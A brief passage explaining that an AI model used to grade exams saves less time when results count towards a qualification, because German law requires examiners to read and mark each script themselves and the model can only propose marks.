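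A model judge may save less grading time than the calculation suggests when exams count towards a qualification. In Germany, the law requires examiners to read and evaluate each script themselves, so the model can only propose marks for them to review.
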